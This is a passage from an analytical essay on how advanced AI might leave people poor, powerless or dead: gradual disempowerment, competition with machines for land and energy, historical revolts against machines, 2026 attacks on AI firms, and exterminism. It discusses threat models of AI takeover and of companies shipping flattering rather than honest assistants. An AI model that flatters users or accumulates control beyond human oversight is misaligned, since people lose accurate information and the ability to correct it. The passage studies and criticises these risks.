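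The result depends on income growing more slowly than the price of necessities. If the household's income grew by 5 per cent a year, necessities would take all of it after about 26 years instead of 13. If income grew by 10 per cent a year, they would never take more than 30 per cent. If the household could manage with half as much food, space and heat, the original 13 years would become about 20.

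Prices must also keep rising, which requires machines' demand for land and energy to keep growing faster than the supply. A surge of data-centre construction could raise electricity prices for a few years, but high prices would encourage people to build more power stations. Farmland is harder to add, though cheap energy could help grow more food on less of it. It is therefore quite extreme to assume that prices rise by 10 per cent a year for 13 years.

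The household would be better protected if it owned property, such as land and a share of a power station, whose income rose as fast as the price of necessities. If this property brought in an extra $9,000 a year at the start, the household could always afford necessities. If it instead provided $5,000 of the original $30,000, the household could afford them for about 19 years.

Rationing could also work if the government reserved actual land and electricity for people. A price cap alone would fail, because farmers and power companies would sell to machines at a higher price. But the reserve would become more tempting to give up as prices rose. If they rose by 10 per cent a year, the reserved land and power would be worth 117 times as much after 50 years. A government that still answered to its people could keep the reserve anyway, but one that no longer needed them might give it up.

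### How people could die out without anyone intending it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people need a lot of resources to live well, and that nothing would guarantee them those resources if they permanently lost influence everywhere. They discuss a scenario from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in which a "production web" of automated companies mine, manufacture and transport things for one another. The companies become too useful and too well defended for anyone to shut down. They gradually use up or spoil things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No company intends to kill anyone, and each may just be meeting its production targets.

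Critch's personal estimate of the chance of extinction through a gradual industrial process is about 50 per cent. This seems much too high, given how many things would have to go wrong. Poverty could kill a great many people without killing everyone. Several million horses still live in the United States because some people like them, and a small part of the world's farmland could likewise feed millions of people. For everyone to die, every government, rich owner and AI system with land to spare would have to fail to protect even a small group. Damage to the air or climate would be more dangerous, because owning plenty of land wouldn't keep people safe from it. But it would also threaten the rich, who would have a strong reason to stop it and the money to do so.

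### Early attempts to measure the process

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, to find tipping points, and to test remedies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that gradual loss of human influence still needs a formal framework, even within military AI. Officers might lose control in steps so small that nobody notices until they have given up their authority.

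The best data so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Losing a skill did not count on its own, since a driver who relies on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars still decides where to go.

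Distorted beliefs were the most common problem, and severe cases of them occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In other cases, users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may partly reflect a change in who sends feedback, and the study can't show whether any particular model caused it. Users also gave moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. These ratings matter more for the larger argument, because companies train assistants partly on what users like.

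None of this measures influence over institutions. A person could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values but still have no say in how the country is run. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link through the workplace, where people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the AI leads those teams to produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, and the teams still outperform people who work alone, such work could spread.

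*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. It covers who produces culture, who selects what audiences see, how much time people spend with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. The production score is one minus AI's weighted share of output. If AI made 60 per cent of a country's music and 20 per cent of its news, and the two counted equally, the score would be 0.6. For selection, human oversight counts only if somebody has the authority to overrule the algorithm and does so often enough. Other institutions could sensibly apply this test to their own AI systems.

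The index could mislead in other ways, though. It would record a loss if people freely chose songs made by AI, and a wide variety of material would get a perfect diversity score even if all of it was bad for them.

### Whether well-advised people would let it happen

In the most detailed criticism, Davidson accepts that most people could lose power to a few owners and officials, but he doubts that those few would lose it too if AI were aligned, meaning that it did what its users intended. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

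His main reason is that leaders could ask AI for advice. A president or chief executive with an honest and extremely capable AI adviser would learn that current policy was leading to disaster, and could find out how to change it. Because the process is gradual, people would also have time to study it and respond.

An honest AI adviser can only help people who want to listen. One commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people want to avoid disaster, but also want to keep their beliefs and not think about unpleasant things. An AI that respected the latter wishes would be following people's preferences even if they ended up dead. If its developers made it push people towards wiser choices, people would no longer be fully in control.

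Users may also stop checking the advice they get. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can only talk. The adviser gains control as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. If a manager goes from following one suggestion in ten without checking it to following nine in ten, the adviser decides nine times as much, even though no single answer has become more powerful. Safety testers could therefore find every answer harmless before release and still miss the danger.

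Others, including some of the people best placed to prevent a loss of human control, might see it happening and accept it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects AI to rule people permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. He would prefer a different outcome but fears extinction more. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco regard such a handover as one of the better outcomes. Davidson himself thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

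These replies make it plausible that millions of people would be badly advised. They are less convincing about the leaders of AI companies and powerful states, who could keep honest models for themselves. Davidson describes how even these leaders might end up without honest AI. If flattering AI sells better, a company may stop offering honest AI on subjects that embarrass it, and then deceive itself about having done so. He finds this story coherent but unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

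### Owners, voters and the pressure to compete

Davidson also objects that losing wages does not mean losing ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the people who own it. If they do, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) also stresses that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

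In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. These are good examples of relative disempowerment, but they don't show how every human owner could lose, because the winners were other people and plenty of aristocrats stayed rich.

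For AI to replace people as owners, it would need property of its own or control over property that people nominally owned. In the thread on *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors made a similar point. A critic had listed several assumptions as safeguards, and the author expected the one about AI rights to be the most important and the first to fail. *How to Count AIs* already proposes companies, called A-corps, that would hold assets for AI agents but have human owners. Those owners might understand very little of what their companies did. The critic replied that most shareholders now understand just as little and still get their dividends.

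Competition could make even well-informed owners give up control. Suppose two rival states each have a loyal AI adviser. Each adviser truthfully says that removing human officers from military decisions would give its side an advantage, whatever the other side does. Both governments follow the advice and end up with armies that they can't overrule, though each would have preferred that both kept their officers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't think that aligning each AI system with its user is enough to keep humans in control.

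Davidson thinks a few countries and companies could reach an agreement, especially since they would deal with each other repeatedly and could use AI to negotiate. But he says they might fail, because a government's AI might have to inspect all the code and training data of another country's AI before trusting it, and the other country might refuse for fear of spying.

Competition also makes some protections for people harder to keep than others. In the earlier example of three countries, a country that paid its citizens a fixed sum fell only slightly behind its rivals, whereas slow decisions in battle could be fatal. Competition would therefore probably push governments to give up human control of weapons long before it pushed them to stop feeding people.

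### Faster disasters and organised resistance

There may not be enough time for a slow decline. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi supports the thesis but thinks that things could go wrong earlier and more dramatically, particularly if the first attempt to align superhuman AI fails. Gradual disempowerment would then be a threat mainly in scenarios where humanity had survived those earlier dangers. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* calls the word "gradual" misleading because the whole process might take between a few months and several years. Such a short timeline would weaken Davidson's hope that people could deal with the problems as they arose.

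One of the paper's co-authors wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he cares about gradual disempowerment partly because it makes a takeover more likely. AI systems that already ran the factories, ministries and armies would have much less left to seize.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe too calm a process and include only feedback that makes things worse. If AI takes people's jobs, they may organise, boycott companies and elect politicians who restrict automation, and each of these would slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues do expect some resistance, but they think rich companies would overcome it with their money and AI's influence on culture.

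Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect, not only to what has happened. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them redundant may act before it does, while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity". It would make a quiet slide into powerlessness less likely, but it could bring serious conflict.

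## Revolt by people who have lost their livelihoods

Forecasts of neglect and slow decline assume that most people would put up with losing their wages and influence, but other forecasters expect them to fight. Like Sterri, Carvalho traces the welfare state to fear of revolution, which he links to the upheaval of industrialisation. If AI made people redundant faster than steam engines did and left them no factories to move to, the upheaval could be worse.

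People with no wages have less to lose by breaking the law. They can also see who has become rich, and may blame those people and try to take their wealth. Some will be educated people who expected good careers and know how to organise, and extremist parties will be looking for recruits. Some evidence supports each of these reasons to expect a revolt, but it concerns quite different kinds of violence.

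### Coffee, oil and war in Colombia

People without a steady job give up much less income by joining an armed group than people with one. Economists call this lost income the opportunity cost of fighting. Fighting is also more profitable when there is more to seize, which Dube and Vargas (2013) call the rapacity effect. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, they tested both ideas on the civil war in Colombia among left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government.

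They counted attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. When the world price of coffee or oil changed, they compared municipalities that produced a lot of it with those that produced little or none. Fighting in one municipality hardly affects the world price of oil, so the comparison should show the effect of prices on violence and not the reverse. Colombia sells enough coffee to affect the world price, so for coffee they relied on changes in supply from other countries.

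| | Coffee | Oil |
|---|---|---|
| How much labour it needs | A lot | Little |
| Change in price | Fell 68% from 1997 to 2003 | Rose 137% from 1998 to 2005 |
| Effect on local income | Lower wages and fewer hours of work | More royalties for the municipal government |
| Extra violence, compared with other places | 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes, 14% more deaths | 14% more paramilitary attacks, and more kidnappings of politicians and leaders |

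Other exports fit the same pattern. Violence rose when sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco became cheaper, and when coal and gold became more expensive. Dube and Vargas also used satellite data to check whether coffee farmers had switched to growing coca for the drug trade, which would itself have brought violence, and found no such switch.

The coffee result suggests that poverty can cause violence and growth can prevent it. The oil result shows that growth can also cause violence if the new income goes to whoever controls a well or a town treasury. AI could affect a whole country like a coffee slump and an oil boom at once. People would earn less from work, while the owners of machines would have much more worth seizing.

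But most of this violence wasn't a revolt of the poor against the rich. Rural landowners and drug barons had set up many of the paramilitary groups, and in the coffee districts paramilitary attacks rose more than guerrilla attacks did. Falling wages made it cheaper for any armed group to recruit young men, but they would matter much less to an army that used machines instead. Colombia also had armed groups before the price of coffee fell, while most rich countries have none that people who lose their jobs could join.

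AI wealth may also be harder to seize than oil money. A gunman can kidnap a mayor and demand oil royalties, but he can't do much with AI chips that need their own power station. But he could threaten to destroy them, and the owner might pay him not to. Even if people had no wages to lose by rebelling, a government could pay everyone a basic income and take it away from rebels, which would restore much of the opportunity cost of revolt.

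Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. Economists have published more than 350 studies of commodity prices and armed conflict since 2002, and they still disagree about whether price shocks start wars. Violence seems more reliably linked to cheap farm goods than to expensive oil.

### Luddites and threshing machines

The most famous revolt against machines was by the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they smashed stocking frames, a type of knitting machine invented two centuries earlier. The knitters objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods and cut pay rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot", since workers who could not legally form a union could still punish a bad employer by breaking his machines.

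The Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand, had more reason to fear the machines themselves. In April 1812, about 150 Luddites attacked Rawfolds Mill, whose defenders fatally wounded two of them. Later that month, Luddites shot dead the owner of another mill. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled counties and made frame-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813, it hanged 17 men at York. Machines were only part of the reason for the unrest, since food was expensive and the war with France had closed export markets.

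The contribution of machines to the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 is easier to measure. Farm labourers could earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh five times as much. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. There were more than 3,000 in all, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

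In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used advertisements in old newspapers and surveys of farming to locate the machines. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of those with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

This comparison could be misleading, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with a lot of clay had seen about as much unrest as others before 1830, but they had fewer machines and later had fewer riots.

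By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, against 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The records evidently miss most machines, because rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a newspaper advertisement that mentioned one. If the records include about one machine in nine, the 6.5 riots would be spread across nine machines, or about 0.7 riots each, which is still more than twice the parish average.

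The machines alone were not enough to cause the riots, which also followed a wet summer, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, and that because someone will always throw a match, we should ask why the forest was dry.

Whether people revolted depended partly on whether they had other ways to make a living. Caprettini and Voth found that in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, each machine was associated with about a third as many riots as in the more distant half. They think that labourers near the towns left to find other work. Machines also led to more riots where landowners had enclosed the common land where labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results tentative because they could not use the soil method for them.

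Both results are worrying if AI can do nearly every job, because redundant office workers could not find work in another town or trade, as a redundant labourer in 1830 could at a cotton mill. The result about common land is a little more hopeful. It suggests that people are calmer when they have some income besides wages, which is a reason to give them assets before their wages disappear.

The threshing machine is also a better comparison for AGI than most later inventions. It did not create skilled jobs to replace the ones it destroyed, because horses, women and boys could run it. It also did little to raise output, so farmers' profits rose largely at the labourers' expense. But AGI would presumably raise output enormously, and a government would have far more to offer angry people than an English parish did. Caprettini and Voth note that technological unemployment has rarely led to unrest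 so far, though they don't expect this to continue automatically.

### Educated people without prospects

The Luddites had skills and status to lose, and historians have often noticed that revolutions need such people. Peter Turchin, a scientist who looks for mathematical patterns in history, blames revolutions on "elite overproduction", which happens when many more people have the education and ambition for high positions than there are positions. He compares it to a game of musical chairs in which players keep joining. The losers have the contacts and skills to lead a movement, and some turn against the system that excluded them.

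In *Ages of Discord* (2016), Turchin measures the pressure for unrest by multiplying three quantities:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is the potential to mobilise ordinary people. It rises as wages fall relative to output per person, and is higher in countries with many city dwellers and people in their twenties. EMP is the same potential among elites, and rises with the number of candidates for each position. SFD is the state's financial distress, which grows with public debt and distrust of the government.

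In Turchin's formula, if AI halved wages while output per person doubled, wages relative to output would fall to a quarter of their previous level and mass mobilization potential would quadruple. If half of the high positions also disappeared, elite mobilization potential would double, making the pressure for unrest eight times as high. But a government that got rich by taxing AI could pay off its debts, and if that cut state fiscal distress to an eighth, the pressure would return to its original level. The formula therefore doesn't predict revolt wherever people lose their jobs. It also stops making sense as wages approach zero, because the pressure grows without limit even if everybody lives comfortably on dividends.

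In 2010, Turchin predicted that the United States would become much less stable in the decade to 2020. The unrest of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 fit his prediction well. Still, this is only one success, and his categories are arguably loose enough to fit many upheavals in hindsight.

Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, an elite whose skills lost their value. They were among the best swordsmen in the world, but they were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. In the 1870s, the government introduced conscription, replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with bonds, and banned them from wearing swords in public. Tens of thousands of rebels, mostly samurai, rose up in the south-west in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them within eight months.

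Most samurai did not rebel, though. Many became officials, teachers or policemen, because the new state badly needed people who could read and give orders. AI could leave redundant lawyers and programmers without similar jobs to move into. If so, a government could offer them only the equivalent of the samurai's bonds.

More recent cases are also mixed. In Tunisia in 2010, about 23 per cent of graduates in the workforce were unemployed, compared with 13 per cent of the whole workforce, and a popular uprising drove out the president in January 2011. In Morocco, unemployed graduates have demonstrated outside parliament for decades to demand government jobs. The king also faced protests in 2011, offered a new constitution, and stayed in power.

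### Votes for extremist parties

Displaced workers who would never start a revolt may still join a movement led by someone else. Germany had about six million registered unemployed in early 1932. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, and their paramilitary force, the SA, grew to more than 400,000 men. The SA recruited heavily among the unemployed and could offer them meals, company and a uniform.

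Unemployed voters were more likely to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis did particularly well among people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who had become poorer but still had work. Mass unemployment can thus bring an extremist party to power even if the unemployed don't vote for it, because it frightens people who still have jobs. The Nazi government later did most of the killing.

Industrial robots provide a milder test. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) examines how they affected voting in Western Europe. It estimates which jobs a person with given characteristics would have had in their region before robots spread, and uses those jobs to measure the person's exposure to robots. Current occupation could be misleading, because someone who lost a job at a car plant might be driving a delivery van by the time they were surveyed. Countries may also adopt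 robots for reasons that affect their politics, so the paper predicts each country's adoption from the pace in other countries.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, found that people who were more exposed to robots gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties. They measured exposure by multiplying a person's likelihood of working in each occupation by how easily machines could do that work and by how fast robots were arriving. The effect remained when they accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional cultural views and globalisation.

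This is good evidence that automation changes how people vote, even when it affects only some workers and most of them find other work. It doesn't show that automation leads to revolt, and people may vote for protest parties instead of rioting, at least while they think their votes count.

The 2019 version also reports that exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. People who are angry but feel powerless may well stay at home rather than revolt. Robots also make it harder for them to organise, since jobs in the most exposed European regions have moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones.

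Colantone sees a reason for optimism, according to his employer, Bocconi University. Foreign competition ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that adopt robots tend to succeed and make money that governments could redistribute. Whether governments do so depends on politics, and the parties that gained votes from automation campaigned mainly on other issues, such as immigration.

### Mass unemployment without revolt

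Losing a livelihood does not reliably make people revolt. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. In 1932, thousands of jobless veterans had camped in Washington until the army drove them out, and voters then replaced the president. Unemployment passed 25 per cent in both Greece and Spain in 2013, and more than half of young people who wanted work had none. There were huge demonstrations and some riots, but the lasting results were that new parties entered parliament and several hundred thousand people left to find work abroad.

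In South Africa, unemployment has been above 30 per cent for years. Local protests are common, and more than 350 people died in a week of rioting in July 2021, which began after a court jailed a former president. But the state survived, and voters took away the governing party's majority in 2024. Even much worse hardship can pass without a revolution. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s and at least as many emigrated, yet the rising of 1848 was little more than a siege of one farmhouse in Tipperary.

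People who lose their livelihoods may not revolt because each of them has little to gain by taking part and much to lose. Suppose a successful revolution would be worth $1 million to every poor citizen, and one more rebel raises its chance of success by one in a million. Taking part is then worth a dollar on average to that rebel, who risks prison or death. People who stay at home get the same benefit if the others win. Revolts therefore need something to make people act together, such as strong friendships, a shared workplace, immediate loot or fury. Former office workers at home in separate flats may not know each other as threshing gangs and cloth workers did, although they can find each other online. Many unemployed people also become apathetic, which makes them harder to organise.

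Statistical studies of civil war mostly confirm that grievance alone is a poor predictor of war. In 2003, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. After accounting for other differences between countries, they found that those with more unequal incomes were no more likely to have a civil war. But the odds of a war starting in a given year were 41 per cent higher where income per person was $1,000 lower. Large populations and mountainous terrain also raised the risk.

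How this applies to AI depends on why poor countries have more wars. Fearon and Laitin thought it was mainly because their governments are weak, with bad roads and badly run police. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler put more weight on how cheaply rebels can recruit, and the Colombian coffee figures support this explanation. So far, poor populations have mostly had poor governments, but AI could produce a rich, well-equipped government with a destitute population. That country would be fairly safe from civil war if Fearon and Laitin are right, but in danger if Collier and Hoeffler are right and rebels still need human recruits.

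Grievance matters more when a particular group shares it. Lars-Erik Cederman and other researchers have found that civil war is more likely where an ethnic group is much poorer than the rest of the country or has no part in its government. Job losses concentrated in one region or minority would then be more dangerous than the same number spread across the whole population.

The risk of revolt may be higher than the history of unemployment suggests. Unemployed Americans in the 1930s could reasonably hope their jobs would come back, and Greeks could move to Germany. If redundancy were permanent and worldwide, people would have neither hope. However, those earlier economies had also become poorer and their governments were short of money, while a government enriched by AI could afford to support everybody. People would be most likely to revolt if they could see that their government had the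 money and still refused to support them.

### Protests and attacks over AI in 2026

Where the motive for violence against AI companies in 2026 is known, it has mostly not been job loss. Early on 10 April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, who they say then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he had written about the risk that AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson.

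Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that threats have become common enough for executives to rethink their security. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and nobody was hurt. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. These cases suggest personal obsessions more than a revolt by people who have lost their jobs.

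Some threats aren't serious. In December, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Anthropic's chatbot that he would blow up the company's headquarters. He was apparently joking after the chatbot's answers frustrated him, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). A rising number of reported threats is therefore only a rough measure of how many people are prepared to attack anyone.

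Other attacks have damaged property. In September, about ten people smashed the windows of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed slogans on its walls, including "burn the data centers". They, or others, also vandalised an AI company's building nearby. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes the attack to people whose elected officials have ignored them, but the slogan is weak evidence of what the vandals wanted, and it doesn't mention jobs.

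In Arizona, a grand jury has indicted a 23-year-old man over an explosion at an electrical substation in Mesa on 21 June. He allegedly tried to put a home-made bomb on a circuit breaker (Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). The substation supplies a nearby data centre (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*), but that alone doesn't make the explosion an attack on AI, since people have attacked substations for many other reasons.

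Data centres have provoked the broadest opposition. By early August, police had arrested at least 37 people in 2026 for protesting against them (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*). Most had been peaceful and most had broken only petty rules. The mood has since got worse in some places, and *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials. These disputes are usually about electricity bills, water, noise and land, but they are relevant here because they show people competing with machines for resources well before most of them have lost any wages.

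Protests about jobs have been peaceful. Montefiore Medical Center in New York laid off 12 experienced nurses and replaced them with AI software, months after its nurses struck and won a contract protecting them from automation. Health workers called a day of rallies across the United States for 4 September, as *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) reports. In Poland, a group that wants a debate about automation and the labour market brought robots to a demonstration, according to AFP's *Robots protest rampant AI in Poland* (2026). Some American technology workers have responded by joining or forming unions, as Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes.

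Many protesters have several motives. On 20 October, demonstrators in several American cities demanded a freeze on AI development. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) reported that the speeches planned for Boston covered jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. A movement with so many complaints can attract both people who have lost their jobs and people who fear extinction, and if mass layoffs came, it could build on these protests.

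Events in 2026 don't show that redundant workers will stay peaceful, because total employment has held up and hardly anyone is yet fully redundant. The nurses at Montefiore still have a union, a contract and colleagues whose work the hospital needs, and they can use all of these before resorting to violence. The Luddites smashed machines partly because the law had denied them such alternatives.

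## Killing from above and fighting over resources

People who never revolt could still die violently if others want them gone or want the resources they live on. A rich minority might kill or confine people it no longer needs. Armed states or factions might fight each other, with everyone else caught in the fighting. AI systems might take the land and energy that keep people alive. These are separate forecasts, and an argument against one often doesn't weaken another.

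### How Frase gets to exterminism

Frase took the word "exterminism" from the historian E. P. Thompson, who had used it for a different dystopia during the cold war. In Frase's account, owners and workers have always fought over money, but they have also needed each other. Once robots do the work, owners no longer need workers, but they still fear that a large, poor population might seize their property. In his book, Frase calls the poor in such a world "merely a danger and an inconvenience", as quoted in a review by Szetela.

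The owners could try to buy off the poor with welfare, but Frase thinks this would only encourage people to demand more. He believes this happened at the height of the welfare state, when employers began to fear for their profits and their control of the workplace. The owners could also retreat to gated communities and private islands and pay for drones and guards. But the poor might still break in, so he thinks the rich would eventually consider killing everybody else.

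In an interview with Mark Karlin, *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, he also describes a slower version, death by "malign neglect", in which the rich might leave people in slums, prisons and refugee camps to die from resource wars, climate disasters and untreated disease. He calls his four futures simplified types and insists that none is inevitable.

Exterminism depends on scarcity, because the rich have a reason to kill the masses only if letting them live decently would leave the rich worse off.

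His weakest claim is that the milder options can't last. Rich countries have been buying people off for most of a century, and voters have sometimes chosen lower benefits. Walls and guards might fail one day, but so might an attempt to kill most of the population, and that attempt would start the revolt the owners feared.

### Death by AI that works as designed

YonatanK, a software developer who writes on LessWrong, thinks that people who worry about AI have paid too little attention to AI that does what its owners want. He compares it to the atomic bomb. The first test, in July 1945, could conceivably have ignited the atmosphere. It didn't, but a bomb that worked as intended was still deadly to the people of the city it fell on.

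He argues that automation supplies both the means and the motive for mass killing. New weapons would let a small group kill enormous numbers of people, and the group would no longer need those people's work. The group wouldn't need AGI, only machines that could do the killing and then give the survivors a good enough life. He considers the second task easy because the Earth supports small populations well. The killers wouldn't have to be suicidal either, because if they released a disease, AI might already have given them the vaccine.

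This also gives him an answer to the objection that any AI strong enough to kill most of humanity would be too dangerous for its owners to build. Once the killers had reduced the population to the size they wanted, they would have no competitors left and could stop developing AI before it threatened them.

YonatanK concludes that the technology is "guaranteed to be lethal for the average person", which is much too strong. At most, he has shown that some people might become able to kill on that scale and might gain from it. But one group with the right weapon would be enough, so his argument doesn't need all owners to be murderous.

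### Fear, land and rivals as motives

Fear of revolt should fade as the owners' machines improve. Machines that could hunt down billions of people could also guard a border against them, at far less risk to the owners. The dangerous period would be earlier, when the owners had the weapons to attempt a massacre but could not yet trust their machines to protect them from a revolt.

The wish for land is a more durable motive, and it has led to very different outcomes. From the late eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tens of thousands of tenants, mostly to make room for sheep. The tenants suffered badly, but killing them would have been murder under a law the state enforced, and they could move to the coast, to Glasgow or to Canada. In the 1880s, sheep farmers arrived on Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the Selk'nam lived. Some ranchers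 paid a bounty for each Selk'nam killed, and the governments of Chile and Argentina did little to stop them. The killings and imported diseases reduced the Selk'nam from perhaps 4,000 people to fewer than 300 by 1919.

The landowners wanted the same thing in both places, but the places differed in whether a state protected the people who were in the way. Many rural men in Britain gained the vote in 1884, and two years later Parliament gave the remaining Highland smallholders secure tenure. Redundant people in an automated economy might have a harder time than the Highlanders in one respect. Highlanders could emigrate to Canada, but owners everywhere could want land for machines, which might leave redundant people with nowhere to go.

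Critics of exterminism reply that the owners would gain very little. If they already received 99 per cent of all income, killing everyone else would raise their income by about 1 per cent. Few people would commit the worst crime in history for that, and some owners would spend heavily to prevent it.

The closest precedent for killing people deemed useless is the Nazi murder of disabled people. In 1940 and 1941, Nazi officials gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and homes for disabled people. Propaganda had presented such patients as useless mouths, and a member of the programme's staff calculated that their deaths would save 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, roughly a thousandth of Germany's national income. The killings went ahead even though the saving was so small, but money wasn't the main motive. The killers believed that the patients' lives were worthless,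 and the calculated savings helped to make murder look financially responsible. Protests, above all by the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen, helped to end the gassings, but medical staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation.

Mass redundancy would let people with such beliefs make the same calculation about nearly everyone. But being useful has never fully protected people. The Nazis also murdered skilled Jewish workers during a severe labour shortage. Ideology and war have been much better warning signs of genocide than unemployment.

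How much moral restraint helps depends on the weapon. One generous owner could feed many people, so if killers can reach only the people on their own land, a few decent owners would save a large part of humanity. With a disease that crosses every border, restraint would help only if nearly everyone who could make the disease chose not to use it.

Fear that a rival will strike first is a much more plausible motive for war between the powerful than for killing the poor. The rivals would be other groups with advanced weapons, and a group could attack them without attacking the unemployed. The exception is again a weapon that would kill both, such as a disease. But a group that planned to release a disease would have to vaccinate its own members beforehand without raising suspicion, and then rely on the vaccine to keep them alive. Its rivals might also have machines set to retaliate.

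### Why rivals fight when both would prefer a deal

Wars destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on the outcome in advance. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two players who have to divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than that.

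More generally, let p be the chance that country A would win a war against country B, and let c_A and c_B be what the war would cost each of them, as fractions of the value of what they are fighting over. If neither likes or dislikes gambling, both prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies:

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The room for a deal is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. It shrinks if machines do the fighting and leaders lose fewer soldiers. It also shrinks relative to the prize if the prize grows and the losses stay the same. Control over the most advanced AI could be a very large prize. But some room remains as long as war causes any losses, so Fearon asks what could stop sensible leaders from making a deal.

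His first answer is private information. If each player in the $100 example is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each might get a better deal by bluffing, so neither can trust what the other says.

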